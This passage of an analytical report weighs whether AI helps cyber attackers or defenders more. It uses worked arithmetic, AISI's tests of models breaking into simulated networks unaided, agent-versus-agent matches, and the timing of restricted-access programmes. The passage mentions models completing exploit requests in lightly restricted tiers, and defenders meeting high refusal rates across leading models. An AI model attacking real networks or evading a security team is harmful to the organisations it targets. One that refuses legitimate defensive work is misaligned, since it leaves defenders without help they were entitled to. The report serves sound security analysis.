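News coverage of the result could mislead someone writing an operator specification. The Jakarta Post reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* identifies this as the fastest run, at an estimated cost of $50. The median run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much, so an operator with $50 and one evening would usually have run out of money and time before the agent finished.

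AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results don't show how the models perform with safeguards on. The results therefore apply to an operator with unrestricted access, such as a trusted tester or someone who has stolen a model. Such access may soon be common. According to KBY Technologies, NCSC expects downloadable models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027.

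AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of what the models can do, since they had no human help or internet access. But it isn't a minimum success rate against real companies, because other conditions made the task easier. The misconfigured router gave the models a head start, although it didn't give them login credentials. AISI had also switched off some of Windows' built-in protections, and the simulated machines lacked the latest security updates. AISI plans to test future models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

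The biggest omission is a security team. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting him out. At the median times, an agent that needs 15.4 hours would go unnoticed about 20% of the time, and one that needs 42.6 hours about 1% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both have perfect scores on the undefended range, but against this team the faster one would succeed many times as often. These percentages are only an illustration, since real detection rates depend on what the intruder does, but they show why the operator's tolerance of being caught still belongs in the specification when an agent does the work.

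Infosecurity Magazine quotes NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic security standards. It thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, though this would not help a small firm with nobody monitoring its network.

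## Comparing both sides in the same unit

Suppose an AI model raises a novice's chance of breaking into a website by 1.5 percentage points and saves the website's security team ten hours a week. We can't subtract one gain from the other to find out who gained more, because they are in different units. The effect of the ten hours on the website's safety depends on how the team uses them. Fixing a flaw that attackers would have exploited will make some attacks fail, but clearing a backlog of harmless alerts won't change the novice's chances.

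Two percentages can be just as hard to compare. Suppose AI raises attackers' success rate from 20% to 30% and the defender's rate of noticing break-ins from 50% to 60%, a gain of 10 percentage points each. Out of 100 attempts, the number of break-ins rises from 20 to 30, and the number that go unnoticed rises from 10 to 12. The equal gains don't cancel out because the first rate is a share of attempts and the second is a share of break-ins.

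Three units can describe both sides:

- Expected successful attacks, which is the number of attackers × the attempts each one makes × the chance that an attempt succeeds. Attackers' AI raises this number and defenders' AI lowers it.
- Cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. An attack that costs $1,000 a try and works 20% of the time costs $5,000 per success.
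- Time, which means comparing how long attackers need to exploit a flaw with how long defenders need to fix it.

The first is the easiest to interpret because it counts what defenders want to prevent. The other two are useful when nobody knows how many attackers there are.

### Three attackers and three rankings

The numbers in this example are invented and cover one year.

| Attacker | Actors | Attempts each | Success without AI | Success with AI | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
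| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 2% | 50 | 200 |
| Criminal groups | 200 | 10 | 20% | 30% | 400 | 600 |
| State teams | 20 | 5 | 60% | 66% | 60 | 66 |

Each way of stating the gain puts the attackers in a different order:

| Measure of the gain | Novices | Criminal groups | State teams | Largest to smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of success rates | 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | Novices, criminals, states |
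| Percentage points | 1.5 | 10 | 6 | Criminals, states, novices |
| Added successes | 150 | 200 | 6 | Criminals, novices, states |

The last row is the one to use for predicting which attackers will claim the most extra victims, but it is also the least certain because it depends on the number of actors. AI would add only 15 successes if there were 1,000 novices instead of 10,000, but 1,500 if there were 100,000, far more than it would add for the criminal groups.

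Counting every success equally can also mislead. If a successful attack costs the victim $20,000 when a novice carries it out, $800,000 when a criminal group does and $100 million when a state team does, the added damage is $3 million from novices, $160 million from criminal groups and $600 million from state teams. Ranking the actors by added damage reverses their ranking by ratio.

### The break-even rule

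The example so far has assumed that defenders do not change. We can express their gain from AI as residual exposure, the share of previously successful attacks that would still succeed after a defender adopts AI. If 100 attacks would have succeeded before adoption and 60 still would, residual exposure is 0.6.

Let A be the number of attempts, p0 and p1 the attacker's success rates without and with AI, and e the residual exposure. Then:

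successes before either side has AI = A × p0

successes after both sides have AI = A × p1 × e

The two are equal when A × p1 × e = A × p0. Dividing both sides by A × p0 gives the break-even rule:

(p1 / p0) × e = 1

The defender is therefore no better or worse off when the attacker's success ratio times residual exposure equals 1. More attacks succeed than before if the product is above 1, and fewer if it is below. The table applies this rule to a well-funded team with a residual exposure of 0.6 and a small organisation with a residual exposure of 0.95. These figures are also invented.

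| Attacker | Success ratio | Well-funded team (0.6) | Small organisation (0.95) | Residual exposure needed to hold level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 0.25 |
| Criminal groups | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| State teams | 1.1 | 0.66 | 1.05 | 0.91 |

The small organisation loses ground to all three attackers. The well-funded team gains on criminals and states but loses ground to novices. Novices still fail almost every time against that team, as their chance of success rises only from 0.5% to 1.2%.

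The rule shows who is falling behind, but not how much harm results. If every target were a small organisation, criminal groups would add 170 successes a year and novices 140, even though the novices' figure in the table is much higher. If every target were a well-funded team, total successes would rise from 510 to about 520, so defenders would be only slightly worse off overall.

### What the rule assumes

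The number of attempts cancels out of the rule only if AI doesn't change that number. If AI also let criminal groups make twice as many attempts, their figure against the well-funded team would be 1.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.8 instead of 0.9. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks, but nobody knows its exact effect on how often they happen. Recorded increases in attacks could also come from better detection.

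The number of attackers can also grow. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers as attracting other attackers, with AI raising both the rate at which they do so and the rate at which new ones arrive independently. Suppose 100 attackers arrive on their own and every attacker attracts an average of 0.5 others, for a total of 200. If that average rises to 0.8, the total is 500, which is 2.5 times as many attackers even if none becomes more skilled.

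The rule also applies the same residual exposure to every attack, but exposure can differ by attacker. A tool that installs published fixes might stop 80% of novices, who rely on known flaws, but only 5% of state teams, who can use unpublished ones. The figures would then be 0.8 for novices and 1.05 for states, so the defender would gain on novices but lose ground to states, whereas the table shows the defender gaining on the well-funded team.

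Attacks that AI has only just made possible may be harder to stop than older ones. Suppose 100 attempts by criminals used to produce 20 successes, and AI raises that to 30. With a residual exposure of 0.6, the rule predicts that the defender's AI will cut this to 18. But if the defender's AI stops 40% of the 20 old successes and none of the ten new ones, 22 attacks succeed, two more than before either side had AI. Researchers can avoid this error by testing the defender's AI against attackers who also have AI.

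Finally, the rule leaves out attackers who move to easier targets, and it assumes that both sides have already adopted AI and that every success does equal harm.

### Speeding up both sides equally

AI can change the outcome even if it speeds up attackers and defenders equally, as Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) show in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. In their model, each flaw stays open until defenders patch it or attackers exploit it, whichever happens first. An "AI amplification factor" speeds up the arrival of new flaws, exploitation and patching.

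Suppose 100 flaws appear each year and attackers win 20% of the races, so they exploit 20 flaws. If AI doubles all three speeds, attackers still win 20% of the races, but there are now 200 races, so they exploit 40. The number can more than double when defenders have limited capacity, because a longer backlog spreads their effort over more flaws and gives attackers more targets.

The conclusion depends heavily on how quickly new flaws appear. If AI doubled the speed of exploiting and patching but no extra flaws appeared, attackers would still exploit about 20 a year in this simple version. AI could increase the number of new flaws by helping people write software faster, or reduce it by finding flaws before the software is released.

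Average times can also obscure how often attackers exploit a flaw before it is patched. Yun and colleagues studied a database of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that patching times were heavy-tailed, meaning that a minority of flaws stayed open far longer than the rest. Suppose nine flaws in ten take five days to patch, the tenth takes 500, and attackers need 30 days to exploit any of them. Attackers then beat the patch for one flaw in ten. An AI tool that halves every patching time cuts the average from about 55 days to 27, but attackers still beat the patch for one flaw in ten because the slow patch takes 250 days.

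This suggests defenders may gain more from working on the right flaws than from working faster on all of them. In simulations using the same database, an adaptive policy for allocating patching effort reduced the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without a larger budget. Real maintainers may not be able to switch between projects as freely as the policy requires, so the practical gain would probably be smaller.

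### Turning benchmark scores into expected damage

Murray and colleagues take the first unit a step further, by multiplying expected successful attacks by the damage from each one. One of their nine scenarios concerns gangs of about ten people who exploit a flaw in a small or medium-sized company's internet-facing systems, steal its data and encrypt its files. Their baseline, without useful AI, is:

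10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The baseline is itself uncertain. Murray and colleagues started from about 700 ransomware affiliates, the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware that other criminals supply. They narrowed these down by size, target and method to a most likely figure of 10 gangs, with a range of 1 to 40. They estimated between 75 and 500 attempts per gang.

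The damage figure adds $650,000 in recovery costs to an average ransom of $165,000, which already accounts for the 70% of victims who don't pay. The average victim therefore loses about five times what the gang receives, so a measure based on attackers' income would miss most of the harm.

To estimate how AI changes the four factors, Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench of real software flaws. The method has four steps:

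1. Rank the problems by difficulty. For Cybench, the ranking uses the time that the fastest human team needed. For BountyBench, language models do most of the ranking.
2. Use an AI model's benchmark results to estimate the hardest problem that it can reliably solve.
3. Ask experts to imagine attackers with an AI that can solve that problem and every easier one, and to estimate each factor. How many gangs would there be, for example, and how often would they get in?
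4. Turn the experts' best guesses and ranges into probability distributions, draw from them many times, and multiply the factors to get a range for total damage.

The third step is the weakest, because an AI's ability to solve coding puzzles is weak evidence of its ability to carry out some parts of a crime. Murray and colleagues used Cybench for ransom negotiation, mainly because it includes cryptography, and acknowledge that neither of the two benchmarks is ideal for this. Their human experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

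The estimates also differed between human experts and a language model. Nine human experts assessed the small-company ransomware scenario, and the model, playing five kinds of specialist, assessed all nine scenarios. On the scenario both assessed, their probabilities were similar, but the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. Most of the disagreement was about quantities such as the number of gangs. Some human experts thought AI would bring in new gangs, while others pointed to barriers that AI can't remove, such as the one-bitcoin deposit that the LockBit ransomware operation required from its affiliates.

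### Why a 60% baseline limited the gain

A gang in this scenario has to complete nine uncertain steps, and its 6.4% overall success rate is the product of the success rates of those steps. The first step, getting into the company's network, works 60% of the time without AI. AI can therefore multiply that rate by at most 1.67, as with the professional intruder in the first section. If the other eight rates stayed the same, the gang's overall success rate would rise from 6.4% to at most 10.7%.

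The simulated experts expected limited gains and cited the high baseline as a major reason. Their most likely estimate for this step was 66% with the AI of late 2025 and 77% with an AI that could solve every benchmark problem. The human experts thought an AI that could solve the harder problems might bring the rate close to 100%.

The success rate of a whole attack can rise by a larger factor than the limit on a single step. If AI raised the success rate of each of the nine steps by a tenth (from 60% to 66%, for instance), the overall rate would rise from 6.4% to about 15%, because 1.1^9 is about 2.4. A trial that tested only the first step could therefore show a small gain and seriously understate the attackers' advantage.

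In two of the nine scenarios, expected damage fell when attackers used late-2025 AI. The simulated experts' explanation was that the tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible for models of that time. But part of the fall comes from the method. The baseline ranges included some very high values, which raised their averages, and the ranges for AI-assisted attacks were often narrower. The average could therefore fall even if a simulated expert's best guess stayed the same.

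Murray and colleagues left defenders' use of AI out of the model because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster. In effect, they set residual exposure to 1. Suppose attackers' AI doubled the expected damage from $102 million to $204 million. If defenders' AI reduced residual exposure to 0.6, the damage would be about $122 million, a rise of 20% instead of 100%. The model's results therefore estimate what attackers could gain against defenders who don't respond, and can't show which side is ahead.

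### The price of an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is a "cost collapse", in which stages of an attack that once took months of expert work become cheap. Their main example is finding an unknown flaw. More people could then afford attacks that only well-funded groups can manage now.

To build their basket of typical attacks, they analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types, including phishing, malware and flooding a service with traffic until it fails. They used records of past breaches and experts' cost estimates to identify the expensive stages of these attacks. At each stage, they propose measuring how long the work takes with AI, how often it succeeds, how much skill it needs and how easily the attacker can repeat it against other targets. A "cost differential score" then summarises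 how much the model could cut attackers' costs.

It makes sense to focus on the stages that take the most time. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, 80 of them spent developing an exploit. An AI that halves the other 20 hours saves 10% of the total, while one that cuts exploit development by 90% saves 72%. A benchmark that gave every stage equal weight might overrate the first AI.

The score's four measures have different units, so somebody has to decide how many hours saved are worth a given reduction in required skill. Attackers will switch to whichever attacks become easiest, so a fixed basket of attacks would understate the change, just as a fixed shopping basket overstates inflation when people switch to cheaper food. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket, which should reduce this error.

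The score also covers only attackers' costs. When a defender is included, cost per success and the break-even rule can lead to different conclusions. For the criminal groups in the invented example, an attempt might cost $1,000 without AI and $500 with it.

| Situation | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Successes per 100 attempts | Successes per $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
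| Neither side has AI | $1,000 | 20% | $5,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the attacker has AI | $500 | 30% | $1,667 | 30 | 60 |
| Both sides have AI (residual exposure 0.6) | $500 | 18% | $2,778 | 18 | 36 |

The well-funded team is ahead by the break-even rule, because 18 attempts in 100 now succeed instead of 20. But each success costs the criminals 44% less, so if they keep spending the same amount, they succeed 36 times instead of 20.

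The right verdict depends on what limits the number of attacks. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, the limit is mostly staff time. They estimate about five working days per attempt and conclude that spending on software and servers doesn't determine how many attacks a gang can make. An AI that made software cheaper would therefore change little, but one that saved staff time could let these gangs attack more companies.

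### Attackers and defenders on the same machines

The models above combine separate estimates for each side. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested both sides at once. In each of 23 matches on a Hack The Box platform, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent attacking the opponent's machine and another defending its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The defending agent had full administrative access to its machine, while the attacking agent started with only the target's network address.

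With two teams in each match, there were 46 results for each side:

| What counts as success | Results out of 46 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker gets in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker gets in and captures a user's flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attacker takes full control and captures the main flag | 1 | 2.2% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender also keeps all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
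| Defender also keeps every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a flaw about twice as often as attackers got in, and the difference was statistically significant. It disappeared when defenders also had to keep services running, whether or not they had to stop all intrusions too. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and could lose points for availability as a result.

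The data are too limited to support Balassone and colleagues' description of the stricter results as near-parity. Under the strictest definition of defence, attackers led by 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 30, so the true difference could range from a small advantage for defenders to a large one for attackers.

The comparison also holds defenders to a stricter standard than attackers. An attacker succeeds by gaining any access, while a defender must meet three conditions under the strictest standard. If attackers had to take full control, their success rate would be 2.2%, lower than the defenders' rate even under that standard, although with so few successes the gap could be due to chance. The same matches can therefore seem to favour defenders, attackers or neither, depending on how success is defined.

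A shared unit removes much of this freedom. If the unit is successful break-ins, the only result to report is that attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines and failed to get into 33. The 15.2% figure is much lower than 33 out of 46 because it excludes machines that stayed secure without a patch and machines whose services went down. Lost service is also a harm, but it belongs in a separate count or in a combined measure such as money.

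The study also has no comparison without AI, so it measures what the agents could do but not how much they helped anyone. Adding matches with undefended machines would give an estimate of residual exposure. If attackers got into 20 of 46 undefended machines and 13 of 46 defended ones, residual exposure would be 13 / 20, or 0.65.

Two of the researchers, including the lead author, have a stake in the result because they work for Alias Robotics, which developed Cybersecurity AI, the framework that ran the agents. The researchers end the study by urging defenders to adopt such tools, and they recommend this one. The stake is a reason to be careful with that recommendation, although they did publish the result of every match. The evidence is also about a 2025 model, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Hack The Box has closed the platform, so anyone repeating the experiment with newer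 models will have to build their own.

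## Judging which side gains first

A software company that can update its products overnight and a hospital that has to test each update for months may receive the same AI model on the same day, yet benefit from it most of a year apart. Attackers differ just as much. The question of which side gains first therefore has no answer until someone names one attacker and one defender. For each of them:

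date of gain = date the capability exists + delay in getting access + delay in putting it to use

The capability has to be specific, such as finding unknown flaws in well-tested software. An attacker has put it to use when they can break into targets they couldn't before. A defender has put it to use when the fixes are running on their own systems, because an attacker can still get in through a known flaw until it is fixed.

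### A worked timeline

Suppose an AI company gives selected defenders a restricted model on day 0, and everyone else must wait for an equally good downloadable model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that wait at four to seven months for cyber tasks, or about 120 to 210 days. The figures below for delays in use are invented.

| Actor | Capability exists | Delay in access | Delay in use | Date of gain |
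| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected team that installs fixes in 30 days | Day 0 | None | 30 days | Day 30 |
| Selected organisation that needs 300 days | Day 0 | None | 300 days | Day 300 |
| Criminal group that waits for a downloadable model | Day 0 | 120 to 210 days | 14 days | Day 134 to 224 |
| State agency with an equally good model of its own | Day 0 | None | 14 days | Day 14 |

The fast team gains 104 to 194 days before the criminal group. The slow organisation gains 76 to 166 days after the criminal group, although both defenders got the model on the same day. If downloadable models were six to ten months behind, as AISI found through most of 2025, the criminal group would gain between day 194 and day 314. The fast team would still gain before it, and the slow organisation might too, by a small margin.

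The head start disappears when the attacker is the state agency, because it never has to wait for access. It beats even the fast team by 16 days. That figure holds only if the agency's model is as good as the restricted one and ready on the same day, which outsiders can't check. If the model came more than 16 days late, the fast team would be ahead again. Few attackers would fit this row, since NCSC's 2025 forecast expected only highly capable states to use AI's full potential.

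The two defenders also differ greatly in how long they are exposed when they gain second. Against the state agency, the fast team is exposed for 16 days and the slow organisation for 286.

A defender can gain early without having the model. Suppose the small accounting firm's software supplier is one of the selected teams and releases a fix on day 14. If the bookkeeper installs it within a week, the firm gains by day 21.

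But a released fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and that by convention whoever found a flaw publishes the details about 45 days after the fix comes out. A flaw reported on day 0 might therefore have a fix on day 14 and public details on day 59. After that, an attacker doesn't need a model that can find unknown flaws. Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent anyone could buy in April 2026 would write and run scripts for known flaws on demand. For flaws like this, the slow organisation's deadline is closer to day 59 than to day 134.

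### How far to trust the four to seven months

The delay depends on what the attacker needs. AISI gave models 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, and GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where an agent has to carry out a whole attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. An expert who wants help with one difficult step may therefore wait less time than a beginner who needs the agent to do everything. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than short tasks.

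AISI also warns that its finding doesn't predict how soon downloadable models will match the unusually large jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later test suggests the wait could be longer. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 was the best downloadable model so far at offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models.

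Other considerations point to a shorter wait. AISI didn't try especially hard to get the best results from the downloadable models, but a determined attacker might. An attacker also may not need a downloadable model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

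Once a downloadable model exists, cost adds little delay. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker downloadable model, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. All these results are about cybersecurity, so they can't be used to estimate when gains occur in biology.

### Who got early access

Anthropic created one head start by limiting the release of Mythos Preview. Its Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

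In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, subject to security checks. They included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That makes about 200 organisations. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, so the programme directly covers at most about one in a thousand of them. It indirectly reaches many more, because a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

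The results depend on whose fixes one counts. By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch on 7 April, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The upper end of AISI's estimated delay was seven months. If that estimate had held for Mythos Preview, the maintainers' head start would have ended on 7 November with about 12% of the reported flaws fixed, according to Anthropic's dashboard at the start of that month.

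OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is open to more organisations but gives most of them less access. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders the general models with fewer safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research. OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations.

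The Red and Blue tiers are far apart on offensive work. OpenAI asked its models for help with tasks such as developing exploits and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95% of the requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% through Blue and 1.5% with ordinary safeguards. The low completion rate through Blue matters little to a team that investigates alerts, but a team that has to prove a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it doesn't really have access until it gets into Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models.

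Restrictions can delay defenders as well as attackers. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber just after delaying its more capable GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing Astra on 3 September with the most advanced cyber features restricted, and vetted customers waited until November for GPT-6 Cyber. A state agency with its own model would not have had to wait.

On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI also announced $1 billion of help for defenders with few resources. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the help is credits, access and training, not cash. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. The new help will go first to groups like water and electricity providers, local governments, smaller banks and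 open-source maintainers.

OpenAI wants these defenders to use the $1 billion within six months, by about early March 2027. If AISI's delay applied to Astra, comparable downloadable models would arrive between early January and early April. A water company that joined in February and needed 60 days to install its fixes would probably finish after attackers had such a model.

OpenAI reports that its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, that could be combined, and that Google fixed the vulnerability. OpenAI also says that after attacks on American water systems, utilities and states used its help to develop patches and confirm fixes without interrupting the water supply, but it doesn't say how many did. Without installation dates for each kind of organisation, outsiders can't calculate when most of these defenders gained.

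### NCSC's 2024 observation

In December 2024, NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"* observed that applying AI to cyber defence would outweigh the uplift in any adversary's capability. The statement does not specify a defender, attacker, date or measure, although it sounds like a prediction that defenders will win.

If the claim covers every pair of attacker and defender, then even the least protected clinic would have to come out ahead of the most capable state under the break-even rule. If it means only that defenders gain more in total, it could be true even if most small organisations lose ground to attackers. NCSC had been more cautious in January 2024, when it wrote that AI in defence would "offset" AI's impact on the threat and that it needed to do more work to understand by how much.

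NCSC (2024), the annual review that the press release accompanied, also warned that defenders' historic advantage was diminishing and that the gap between threats and the UK's defences was widening. These statements are compatible because factors other than AI also change the threat. For instance, the NCSC expected the spread of commercial hacking tools to transform it. Suppose such tools raise the number of successful attacks from 100 to 150. Attackers' AI then adds 20%, making 180, and defenders' AI stops a quarter of those, leaving 135. Defenders have gained more from AI than attackers have, since the total fell from 150 to 135, but 35 more attacks succeed than before the tools spread.

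NCSC's earlier statement was about uplift and didn't name the defender, while its May 2025 forecast of a digital divide was about the vulnerability of defenders who fail to keep pace. The models had also improved between the two. The statements therefore don't show that NCSC changed its mind about any one attacker and defender.

### RAND's two reports

RAND's reports of May and June 2026 also seem to disagree, this time about how much AI helps novices attack. Both measured success at solving the same challenges, but the May report tested novices with chatbots, while the June report tested agents run by RAND's own researchers. Although the reports came out about a month apart, the first used models from about August 2025 and the second used models that were current in April 2026.

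The second report puts the novice's gain at an earlier date, at least against some defenders. It doesn't show that novices gained before defenders did, because neither study measured a defender's gain.

The practical warning from Sperisen and colleagues does imply a defender, though, namely an organisation that hasn't installed the available fixes. They think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". A head start with Mythos Preview would hardly matter to such an organisation, because the novice is using a public model against flaws that already have fixes.

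### Claims about Glasswing and the wider contest

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing was helping the most systemically important defenders gain "an asymmetric advantage". In its June announcement, it expressed hope for "a permanent advantage for defenders". Both statements concerned the same model, but the second extended the advantage from a selected group to defenders in general, and from the present to the indefinite future. The results from the first 50 or so partners are evidence for the first claim but can't establish the second.

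Press coverage in November gave nearly the opposite impression. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported on VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

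The figure of 217 is much lower than the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard, perhaps partly because Anthropic has made only 7,349 of its findings public. By either count, most of the flaws have no known fix.

The count covers other defenders, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about its partners. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. That part excludes flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly fix. Anthropic's claim and VulnCheck's criticism therefore concern the same model but different defenders and outcomes. A large software company may have benefited months ago, while a volunteer maintainer has mainly ended up with more work to do.

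Fleischer (2026) puts the responsibility on defenders in *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*: "AI doesn't inherently favor the attacker. Failing to act does." That fits an organisation that takes 300 days to install fixes it could install in 30, but not a volunteer with no spare hours or a hospital whose old computer can't take updates.

### The case for each side

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that defenders can gain first if they act in time. An AI developer with the best model can choose who uses it first, and an attacker without a comparable model has to wait. Software makers also have the source code and can protect millions of users with one update. Anthropic expects software makers eventually to catch flaws before release, leaving attackers fewer to find. The defender in this argument is usually a company that controls its own code, and the attacker is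 a criminal or novice who depends on other people's models.

The evidence for that pair is fairly good. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any downloadable model had shown comparable ability. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. That low count is consistent with defenders gaining first, but it's weak support because it leaves out unnoticed attacks and attackers have no use for many flaws.

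The argument that attackers gain first starts with how long each side takes to put AI to use. An attacker needs nobody's approval to try a new tool, and can stop searching after finding one flaw that works. A defender has to check reports, test updates and sometimes take a service offline. Murray and colleagues expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes critical infrastructure organisations that have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences. Anthropic partly accepts this argument, warning of an "interim period" in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

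In this second case, the defender is a volunteer maintainer, a water company or a small firm, and the attacker is anyone with a capable agent. VulnCheck's figures and RAND's re-test both support this case, though neither includes a count of successful attacks on such defenders.

Each side is probably right about the attacker and defender it compares, but they still disagree about whether slow defenders can speed up before attackers get comparable models. OpenAI is betting $1 billion that they can, and its pilot for water systems includes training because access alone isn't enough. The backlog of unpatched open-source flaws is a reason for doubt, since the maintainers had enough reports but too little time to fix the flaws.

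A defender also has to beat attackers more than once, because new models keep arriving. Suppose a developer gives selected defenders a better model every 90 days, and each model finds flaws that the previous one missed. The fast team beats the criminal group every time. If downloadable versions take seven months to appear, the slow organisation is exposed for 76 days per model, or about 84% of the time. If they take four months, it is exposed for 166 days per model, so the periods overlap and it is always exposed to some newly found flaws. Cutting its delay from 300 days to 130 would end the exposure in both cases, but it would still be too slow for flaws whose details become public on day 59.
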